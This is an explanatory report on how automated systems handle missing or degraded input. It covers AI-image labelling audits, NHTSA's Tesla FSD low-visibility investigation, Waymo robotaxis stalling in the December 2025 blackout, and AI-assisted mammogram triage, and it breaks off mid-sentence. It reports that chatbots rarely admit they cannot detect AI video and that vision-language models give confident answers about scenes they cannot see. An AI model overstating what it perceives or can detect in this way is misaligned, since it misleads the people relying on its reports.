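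Platforms can also use such records, or invisible marks in the picture, to add their own labels. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Labelling also varied by generator. According to a summary by the news standards body IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to the output of its own generator.

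A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real. Suppose people post 100 real and 100 AI-generated images on Instagram, and the platform labels 14 of the generated ones and none of the real ones. Of the 186 unlabelled images, 86 are AI-generated, or 46%, compared with 50% of all 200. At LinkedIn's rate, a quarter of the unlabelled images would still be AI-generated. Both figures understate the risk from deliberate deception, because the audits used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and an attacker can choose a generator that leaves no mark. Software should record an absent label as missing input, not as evidence that the image is real.

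Reviewers can also use the AI companies' own checking tools. OpenAI announced a public one in May 2026, according to AI Productivity. In August, Indicator looked for such tools from a range of AI providers and found that seven had none, although new laws appeared to require them. Only one of the other providers had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. General chatbots are not a good substitute. In NewsGuard's tests with AI-generated videos, only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 10% of Gemini's and 13% of Grok's stated that the chatbot could not detect such content.

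For many clips, the reviewer will have no provenance record, and sometimes no other footage or reachable witness. The next step depends on what decision the clip will inform. If a video message appears to show a director ordering an urgent transfer and nobody can reach the director on a known number, the payment should wait. A newsroom that can't verify a clip can hold it back, or report that it is circulating but unconfirmed.

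## Car cameras that lose sight of the road

A payment or news report can wait while someone checks a doubtful video, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while its software checks whether its cameras can still see the road, so its fallback has to act within seconds. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies entirely on cameras to follow the road and detect other vehicles. The driver must stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how FSD performs when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view.

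### Nine crashes and 3.2 million cars

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the investigation began with four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. NHTSA estimated at the time that 2,410,002 vehicles had FSD.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* explains that this is often the last step before a recall. The investigation now covers nine crashes, including the fatal one, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. In October 2026, Digital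 Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as an engineering analysis and mentioned no resulting recall.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

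These findings are preliminary. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" and has not concluded that the cars have a defect. The nine crashes do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far people drove with FSD in fog or glare, or how often the system warned them in good time. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

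### Tesla's reply and software updates

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It then introduced a degradation monitor, software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to this monitor. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though not necessarily prevented them. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

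NHTSA also reviewed Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. Even if the capability works as claimed, it may help little with fog and dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the lens.

Another update, in 2024, changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks why Tesla did this and whether it studied the effect on drivers. A driver who is looking at the road, or at a phone, can easily miss a silent message on a screen. NHTSA also asks for all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests an argument for keeping radar, but NHTSA does not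 describe the document's conclusions.

Little of Tesla's reply is public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) calls FSD a Level 2 system, in which the driver supervises the car continuously. A month later, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently, saying competitors could learn from them and "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. Tesla asked for all of a later answer to be kept confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Most answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them.

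### What a two-second warning allows

When a camera degrades, the monitor has to detect the problem, and the system then has to slow the car or warn the driver. A warned driver has to look up, understand the situation and brake or steer. NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between fog or glare coming into view and the monitor detecting it, between detection and the alert, and between the alert and FSD switching itself off. It also asks which conditions the monitor cannot detect.

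At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a two-second warning leaves 60 metres. A car that brakes hard, losing 7.5 metres a second of speed every second, needs all of that distance to stop:

30² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres

Braking would therefore prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle only if the brakes came on fully at the instant of the warning. A driver who took one second to brake would hit the obstacle at about 76 km/h, and one who took two seconds would hit it at full speed.

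Real drivers often take longer than that. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. The simulated car drove itself and asked them from time to time to take back control. When they had nothing else to do, the median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds. With the first median and an invented delay of one second for the monitor, the chain looks like this:

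| Step | Time | Distance from 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises the degraded view | 1 s | 30 m |
| The driver takes over | 4.6 s | 138 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 4 s | 60 m |
| Total | 9.6 s | 228 m |

Eriksson and Stanton studied requests without an emergency, so their drivers had no reason to hurry. People who see brake lights ahead will often react faster. An FSD driver should already be watching the road and need not wait for an alert. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog and that he swerved at the last moment. But drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand the situation, and the slowest drivers matter more for safety than the median, because a system designed around the median would give half of drivers too little time.

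The system can gain time by slowing down as soon as the view deteriorates. At 15 metres a second, a driver who takes two seconds to start braking travels 30 metres before braking and another 15 while braking, so the car stops within the original 60 metres. But sudden braking without a good reason can cause a collision from behind.

Alerts involve a similar trade-off. Suppose a monitor checks the view once a second and wrongly reports a problem in one check out of 10,000. Someone who drives for ten hours a month will get three or four false alarms, and may learn to ignore them. If the monitor waits for three bad checks in a row, most of those false alarms will disappear, but every genuine warning will come two seconds later, after the car has covered another 60 metres. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility,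 and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

### Drivers who may not know they need to act

An alert works best if the driver already knows what to do in response. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the first four crashes might not have known that they were responsible for deciding in which conditions to use FSD. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA extended the concern to all nine crashes, whose drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle or that they had to step in.

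NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Musk replied to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, and wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has not shown that any driver in the nine crashes relied on such a statement. A driver who believed Musk's claim would have less reason to take over when fog appeared.

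Tesla also uses a camera inside the cabin to check whether the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, this check does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore weaken two safeguards at once, because it dazzles the road-facing cameras and makes the driver put on sunglasses. Testers who examine the two systems separately would miss this combination.

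### Cars that have to stop by themselves

With a Level 2 system, the driver is the fallback from the start of the journey. The warning is a second safeguard, in case the driver has stopped watching or has not realised how little the cameras can see. If the driver may legally look away, the car must also keep driving safely until the driver responds, and stop if nobody does. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems of this kind, normally requires the system to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins the stopping manoeuvre. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once.

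A car with no driver has to reach a safe stop by itself. Before Tesla's planned robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025, NHTSA asked the company how the cars would handle poor visibility. FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla's Austin 'Robotaxi' plan raises questions from U.S. safety agency* reports that the agency asked whether a car would respond differently if visibility became poor during a ride than if it was poor from the start. This matters because an operator can refuse a ride that would begin in fog, but a car already on the motorway has to get out of the traffic.

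A car travelling at 30 metres a second needs ten seconds and 150 metres to stop, even if it immediately starts braking at a gentle 3 metres a second squared. If its cameras lose sight of the road at the start, it needs other sensors or a recent picture of the road to cover that distance safely. A car that stops in its lane may then be hit from behind, because the drivers following it are in the same fog. The car should therefore start slowing down and looking for a place to pull over while its cameras still show enough of the road to reach one. A remote helper may be able to advise it, but the helper's view comes from the same degraded cameras.

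### Planting camera faults before release

Engineers can test how a system handles these failures by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. In recorded drives, they can blur the frames, add mud to part of the picture, drop frames or keep repeating the last good one. A frozen picture is a useful test because each frame still looks sharp. If the car has several kinds of sensor, they can also make the sensors disagree, for example by removing a lorry from the video but leaving it in the radar data.

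A recorded drive shows whether the monitor detects the fault, but not whether the car would have stopped, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the software does. To test stopping, engineers need a simulator in which the car's braking changes the camera images that follow. On a test track, they can cover a lens, blow artificial fog across the road or point a strong lamp at the cameras, with a soft dummy as the obstacle and a safety driver on board. Each run needs a matching run with clean cameras. The test record should give the time of every step that NHTSA asks about, because even if the monitor detects all the fog, a three-second delay lets the car travel another 90 metres.

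Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested faults of this kind in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They asked 12 vision-language models questions about driving scenes in 17 settings, including clean pictures, corrupted ones and no picture at all. The models often gave plausible answers drawn from general knowledge or the wording of the question, especially when the picture was degraded or missing. They could therefore sound competent about a road they could barely see, like the models that failed to report a missing image. The researchers also found that unbalanced test data and weak scoring concealed the problem. For example, if most cars in a test drive straight on, a model that always answers "straight on" will score well even when it can't see the road.

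Xie and colleagues tested answers to questions, so their result does not show how a production car's monitor would behave or when it would alert a driver. Artificially added faults can also be simpler than real ones. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and may thicken over several seconds, while a filter that whitens the whole picture evenly is easier to recognise. Monitors trained on the testers' filters may do well in the test but badly on the road. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it used to train and test its monitors, and how often the monitors were right and wrong.

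The number of test runs limits what a result with no failures can prove. If a monitor recognises the fog in all 300 of its runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent runs). If each of the 3.2 million cars under investigation drove into similar fog once, a 1% failure rate would mean about 32,000 missed warnings.

Tests of the software also leave out the driver who has to respond. NHTSA asks Tesla for its research on drivers' reaction times and the criteria it used to recruit participants. An employee who knows that a fault is coming will probably take over sooner than a customer who has driven for months without needing to. A more realistic drill would put ordinary drivers through a long, uneventful simulated journey, without telling them what is being tested, and introduce the fog near the end.

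## Robotaxis asking for human help during a city blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco, and robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sent more requests for help than the company's staff could answer. Cars across the city stopped in the road while waiting for a reply, even though their cameras were working. A dark traffic light resembles a missing input because the car can see the light but not the colour it needs. Waymo's cars had a reasonable rule for dark lights and could consult staff, and this arrangement had worked in smaller outages.

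### The evening of 20 December

Fortune reported that a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in turn. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may occasionally also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. Staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion.

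At 4 pm, Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which carries the Chronicle's story, quotes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 pm he wrote that a car was stopping a fire engine from reaching a fire. She answered his first reports of blocked streets with a thumbs-up emoji. Waymo paused its service at 6 pm, but she did not confirm the pause in writing until 8:24 pm, after they had spoken by phone.

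A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo apologised and said the surge had also slowed its hotline for first responders.

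SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. The magazine Fast Company reviewed city documents, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of its article, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although ordinary gridlock may have caused some of the stops. City dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the calls.

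### Many requests with one cause

It makes sense for a single car to ask for human help at a dark junction, because the answer normally takes seconds and a mistake could kill someone. Asking becomes a problem only when many cars do it at once.

Suppose a fleet has 2,000 cars. In an ordinary week, each car meets one dark traffic signal, and the cars ask for help at one in ten of these signals, so staff get a request about every 50 minutes. In a blackout, each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and the cars still ask for help at one in ten. Staff then get 100 requests a minute, about 5,000 times the ordinary rate, although no car has changed its behaviour or made a mistake.

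Such requests are correlated, which means that one event causes many of them and they arrive together. When requests are independent, some cars' busy minutes coincide with other cars' quiet ones, and the total stays fairly steady. In a letter of 17 February 2026, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published, Waymo explains that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to plan its staffing. A forecast of that kind can anticipate Friday evening but not a fire at a substation. (An attacker can also provoke a surge on purpose.)

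### Fifteen minutes behind after an hour

Suppose the staff in the example can clear 80 requests a minute. With 100 arriving, the queue grows by 20 a minute, so after an hour 1,200 requests are waiting. If staff answer them in order, the newest has to wait for all the others:

wait = (100 − 80) × 60 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes

After ten minutes the wait was only two and a half minutes, so the problem is easy to underestimate early on. Even if requests drop to 60 a minute after that hour, staff need another hour to clear the backlog.

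This assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car sends no new ones. In a fleet of 2,000, this effect alone would stop the queue growing at about 400 cars, with a wait of five minutes. However, a car waiting in a traffic lane also blocks the cars behind it, some of which then need help. If each waiting car causes one extra request every 20 minutes, the two effects cancel out and the queue still reaches 1,200 cars.

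In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that Saturday. Before Waymo published its account, he suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the effect of five remedies on the same hypothetical hour. In that hour, cars send 60 of every 100 requests only to check whether the signal is out, and 10 of every 100 requests come from cars that are blocking someone.

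| Remedy | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Waiting after an hour | Wait for the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| A quarter more staff | 100 | 100 | Few | Short |
| Telling every car about the outage | 40 | 80 | Few | Short |
| Half as many confirmations | 50 | 80 | Few | Short |
| Blocking cars first | 100 | 80 | 1,200 | Short for blocking cars, 17 minutes for others |
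| Cars leave the lane after one minute | 100 | 80 | 1,200, with about 100 in the road | 15 minutes |

More staff helps only up to the size of surge the operator planned for. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the example needs 50 agents instead of 40, but a blackout that produced 200 requests a minute would need 100 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. The operator could call in trained reserves, but if they need half an hour to log on, 600 requests would already be waiting in the original example. Clearing those within another half hour, while new ones keep arriving, would take 60 agents in total.

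Telling every car about the outage is more efficient because one answer replaces thousands. But it answers only the question the cars have in common, not whether a cyclist is about to cross in front of a particular car. A message to the whole fleet can also spread an error to every car, for example if one traffic light in the blacked-out area has backup power and still works. Each car should therefore use the message to interpret what its cameras show, but still check the light in front of it.

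Police also directed traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, so the four-way-stop rule did not apply there. A car that crosses dark junctions more decisively needs to recognise an officer's signals. This was still a weakness in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its robotaxis to fix, among other things, how they handle manually controlled junctions (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

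Asking for fewer confirmations shortens the queue immediately, but some of those checks may have prevented accidents. Halving them in the example removes 3,000 checks an hour. If one in 200 would have stopped an unsafe crossing, 15 more unsafe crossings would go ahead each hour. Waymo's letter suggests that many checks are unnecessary, because a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the question itself before an agent answers. The letter does not explain why cars still stood waiting on 20 December. Remote staff can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

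Prioritizing robotaxis' requests for help can let an ambulance through, even though it does not shorten the queue of requests. Somebody has to know which car is in the way. The order may also matter, because if one robotaxi is trapped behind another, answering the one at the back first will not get it moving. Smith warns that prioritizing requests this way is difficult for a system that treats every car separately.

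The safe default limits the harm from a delay, whatever caused it. According to the letter, a Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. A car could do the same when its connection works but nobody has answered within, say, a minute. In the example, the only cars still in the road would then be those that had asked for help in the last minute. If one car in five found no space, about 320 would be in the road, far fewer than 1,200. Smith writes that a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, rather than Level 4, which does not.

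An operator can also stop offering rides. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. In the example, a rule that halted new trips once the wait passed two minutes would take effect after eight minutes.

Telling the fleet about the outage and cutting confirmations would have helped most on 20 December, because these measures stop the queue from forming. But they only address dark traffic lights, and the next surge may come from a flood or an earthquake. An operator therefore also needs priority rules and a safe default, which work even if nobody foresaw the cause.

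### What Waymo changed and what it discloses

Three days after the outage, Waymo announced software updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and the training it offers first responders. At the March hearing, it said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a kind of triage for urgent problems. These measures match three of the remedies above, but neither account reports how much they shortened the wait.

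Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent if every car is on the road. The figures date from February 2026, so they do not show how many agents were working during the blackout. Fewer agents could help with a given request, because Waymo assigns each request only to an agent certified for that type. The agents work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and the team that handles collisions and talks to the police is entirely in the United States.

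Waymo's agents give the car advice, which it can reject, but they do not steer it. The company has one tool for moving a stopped car remotely, which takes it from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. That might help clear a junction, but it takes an agent longer than a quick confirmation.

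At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. In its letter, it withheld the frequency of requests as a trade secret. All seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that number, an outsider cannot tell how much spare capacity 70 agents have.

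### Bad management or an unusual event

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Waymo called the outage a widespread event and a unique challenge, and blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the number of traffic signals that went dark.

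Waymo has a point about the traffic. The authorities advised residents to stay at home, and some cars would have got stuck whatever the company did. Pausing the service earlier would not have prevented every problem, because every robotaxi would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach its depot or find somewhere to park.

But Waymo's explanation supports Koopman. The company attributes the backlog to confirmation rules from its early deployment, which it is now adapting to the size of its fleet. Waymo chose both the rules and the fleet size. The risk was also foreseeable, since Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covers overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. A manager who sees the queue growing can also stop sending out cars without knowing the cause.

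Later problems at a planned event make the blackout look less exceptional. *San Francisco AV Regulations* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that a fireworks display on 4 July 2026 drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront, and that Waymo cars stuck in the traffic blocked lanes and trapped shuttle buses. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of charge while idling.

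When heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, Waymo acted earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars still blocking flooded junctions, so an early pause limits the number of stranded cars but doesn't keep every car from getting stuck. Koopman's judgement is therefore better supported than Waymo's, though he may place too little blame on the software, because making a car wait in a traffic lane is a design decision as well as a management one.

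### New rules in California and Washington

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. The DMV had published a first draft in August 2024, and part of the rules implements a law from that year, so they were not simply a response to the blackout. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists two time limits. First responders must be able to get an answer over a car's voice link within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close an area to robotaxis, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions, three days before the fireworks. Both time limits start when an official calls or sends a message,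 so neither covers a car's own request to a remote agent.

Companies must now also report immobilised cars. Until this year, the DMV learned of them only from news reports and social media, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Each report must give the length of the stop, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time, which should make correlated failures visible. However, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely, so a car that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drove off by itself would not count. About 63 of the nearly 1,600 long stops on 20 December would meet the definition.

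Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also limit the company's fleet, area or hours. In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, but Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*, attributes the ban to cars that entered construction zones, not to remote staffing.

In late July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state to go further and make companies prove that their robotaxis can withstand major surges before deploying them at scale. He also wants companies to show they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies and share live data with the city. Soon after the blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, had argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that large fleets should need extra permits. Cummings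 also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff.

Federal requirements are further off. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, then opened a consultation that includes remote assistance. City transport officials were still submitting comments in September, as NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) shows. NHTSA hopes to complete performance standards for driverless cars before President Trump's term ends, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

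### A surge drill

The system would have passed a test with one car at one dark junction on 19 December. It would also have passed with ten cars, because a few dozen agents can answer ten requests at once. Testers can expose the fault only by sending requests faster than the agents can answer them.

They can do this with simulated cars, while the agents on duty use their normal tools and do not know when the surge will start. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, but a surge drill, like a test of a car's braking, needs a simulator that responds. It has to leave an unanswered car in its lane and let traffic build up behind it. For the invented fleet, the drill could have four runs:

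| Run | Requests a minute | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | Normal |
| Surge | 100 for one hour | Normal |
| Surge on a poor network | 100 for one hour | Messages take 20 seconds and one in ten gets lost |
| Surge with a centre down | 100 for one hour | One operations centre drops out after 15 minutes |

The poor network is a harder test than a complete loss of contact. A car can pull over when it detects that it has lost its connection, but it may keep waiting if it still gets an occasional message. After these runs, testers should keep raising the number of requests until the queue becomes unmanageable, so that the operator knows how many it can handle.

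The testers should plant a few cases with known correct responses among the routine requests. In one, a car blocks an ambulance and a dispatcher phones to report it. In another, two robotaxis block each other. In a third, a police officer is directing traffic at a junction, and in a fourth, the traffic light at a junction still works. Comparing the agents' responses to these cases with those from the control run shows whether agents make more mistakes under pressure, which can't be learned from counting answers per minute.

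The main result is the time to clear, measured from the first request that waits more than two minutes until no robotaxi is stopped in a traffic lane. Testers should also record how long the ambulance waited, how quickly someone answered the dispatcher, and when a manager paused the service. The operator should set limits for all of these before the drill.

The agents will not be able to get some cars moving, so part of the drill has to take place on real streets with retrieval crews. If ten crews each need half an hour per car, retrieving 63 cars takes three and a half hours, and the crews have to drive through dark junctions to reach them. The testers should start some of the cars with nearly empty batteries.

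## Mammograms shared out between AI and radiologists

Waymo's staff had to answer confirmation requests that many cars may not have needed to send, while other cars blocked the road. Breast screening also uses people's attention on many cases that may not need it. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, although in Sweden they find cancer in only about one in 200 women screened. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. An AI system that scores each mammogram could indicate which ones need a second reader, but if it scores a cancer too low, the radiologist who would have caught it could never see the mammogram.

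### When a review is worth its cost

One rule for handing over a case compares expected costs, where an expected cost is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The system should pass a case to a person when:

p × E > r + h × E

Here p is the machine's chance of error on the case, h is the reviewer's, E is the cost of an error and r is the cost of a review. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the reviewer errs 3% of the time. Handing over then costs 2 + 3 = 5 on average, so it is worthwhile whenever the machine's chance of error exceeds 5%. At 4%, the machine is slightly worse than the reviewer, but a review would cost 2 and save only 1 on average.

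The reviewer's 3% error rate is an average, and people also do worse on bad images. If the reviewer errs on 20% of blurred mammograms, the threshold for those rises to 22%, and a machine with a 21% chance of error should keep the case rather than hand it over. Taking a new picture, which screening programmes call a technical recall, would be better than either reading. If the new picture adds 8 to the expected loss and the reviewer then reads it with the usual 3% error rate, the total is 13, compared with 21 for the machine and 22 for the reviewer on the blurred image.

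The two kinds of error also differ in cost. Suppose a missed cancer costs 1,000 and recalling a healthy woman for more tests costs 10. If the machine clears a mammogram that has a 0.5% chance of showing cancer, the expected cost is 5. If the mammogram instead goes to a reviewer who misses a fifth of cancers and needlessly recalls 1.5% of healthy women, the expected cost is about 3.15, including 2 for the review. The case should therefore go to the reviewer, even though the machine is 99.5% likely to be right.

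### Damaged images with a confident score

The rule depends on the true value of p for each image, but the machine only estimates it. When the input is damaged, that estimate can stay low, just as models stayed confident when video, sound and text disagreed.

Suppose the AI estimates a 2% chance of error on each of 1,000 mammograms. This estimate is correct for 900 of them. In the other 100, part of the breast is out of view, and the AI errs on 40%, but its estimate remains 2%. Radiologists notice the problem and still err on only 3% of these 100.

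| Policy | Cost on 900 sound images | Cost on 100 damaged images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the reported 2% and hand over nothing | 1,800 | 4,000 | 5,800 |
| Hand over everything | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Hand over only the damaged images | 1,800 | 500 | 2,300 |

No threshold on the machine's score can produce the last row, because the damaged images have the same score as the undamaged ones. That requires a separate check of the image, such as whether the whole breast is in the picture.

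### CoDoC and learning when to defer

Developers can have software learn from past cases when to defer to a person, instead of setting a threshold by hand. An early example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and does not analyze the image itself. It uses the AI's score, the doctors' conclusion and the true diagnosis from each past case to estimate, for each range of scores, whether the AI or the doctors were more often right. If the AI had been right in 70% of past cases with middling scores and the doctors in 85%, CoDoC would send new cases with such scores to doctors.

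On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced the doctors' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested. Both results were calculated from old records, not from use in patient care. CoDoC also has the weakness shown in the table above. If the AI gives a damaged image a confident score, CoDoC would leave the image with the AI, because the AI was usually right when it gave similar scores.

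Researchers have since reported results from real screening that used simpler rules, based on fixed score thresholds. In a Spanish study, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and AI alone cleared the rest as low risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this approach found 15% more cancers but recalled nearly 15% more women. Under this rule, no radiologist sees a damaged image that gets a low score.

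### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a more cautious rule, which kept at least one radiologist for every examination. As of January 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

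The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how, once a woman's images were complete, software assigned her examination at random to AI-supported reading or to two radiologists without AI. The women and the staff who took the images did not know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group they would read.

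In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1–9, and two read each one that scored 10. In both groups, a second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent. Readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

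The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. It did influence the radiologists, who saw its score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. For the highest-scoring 1% or so, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of this group, so they evidently did not follow the AI blindly.

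An earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, gives the cancers found at each score:

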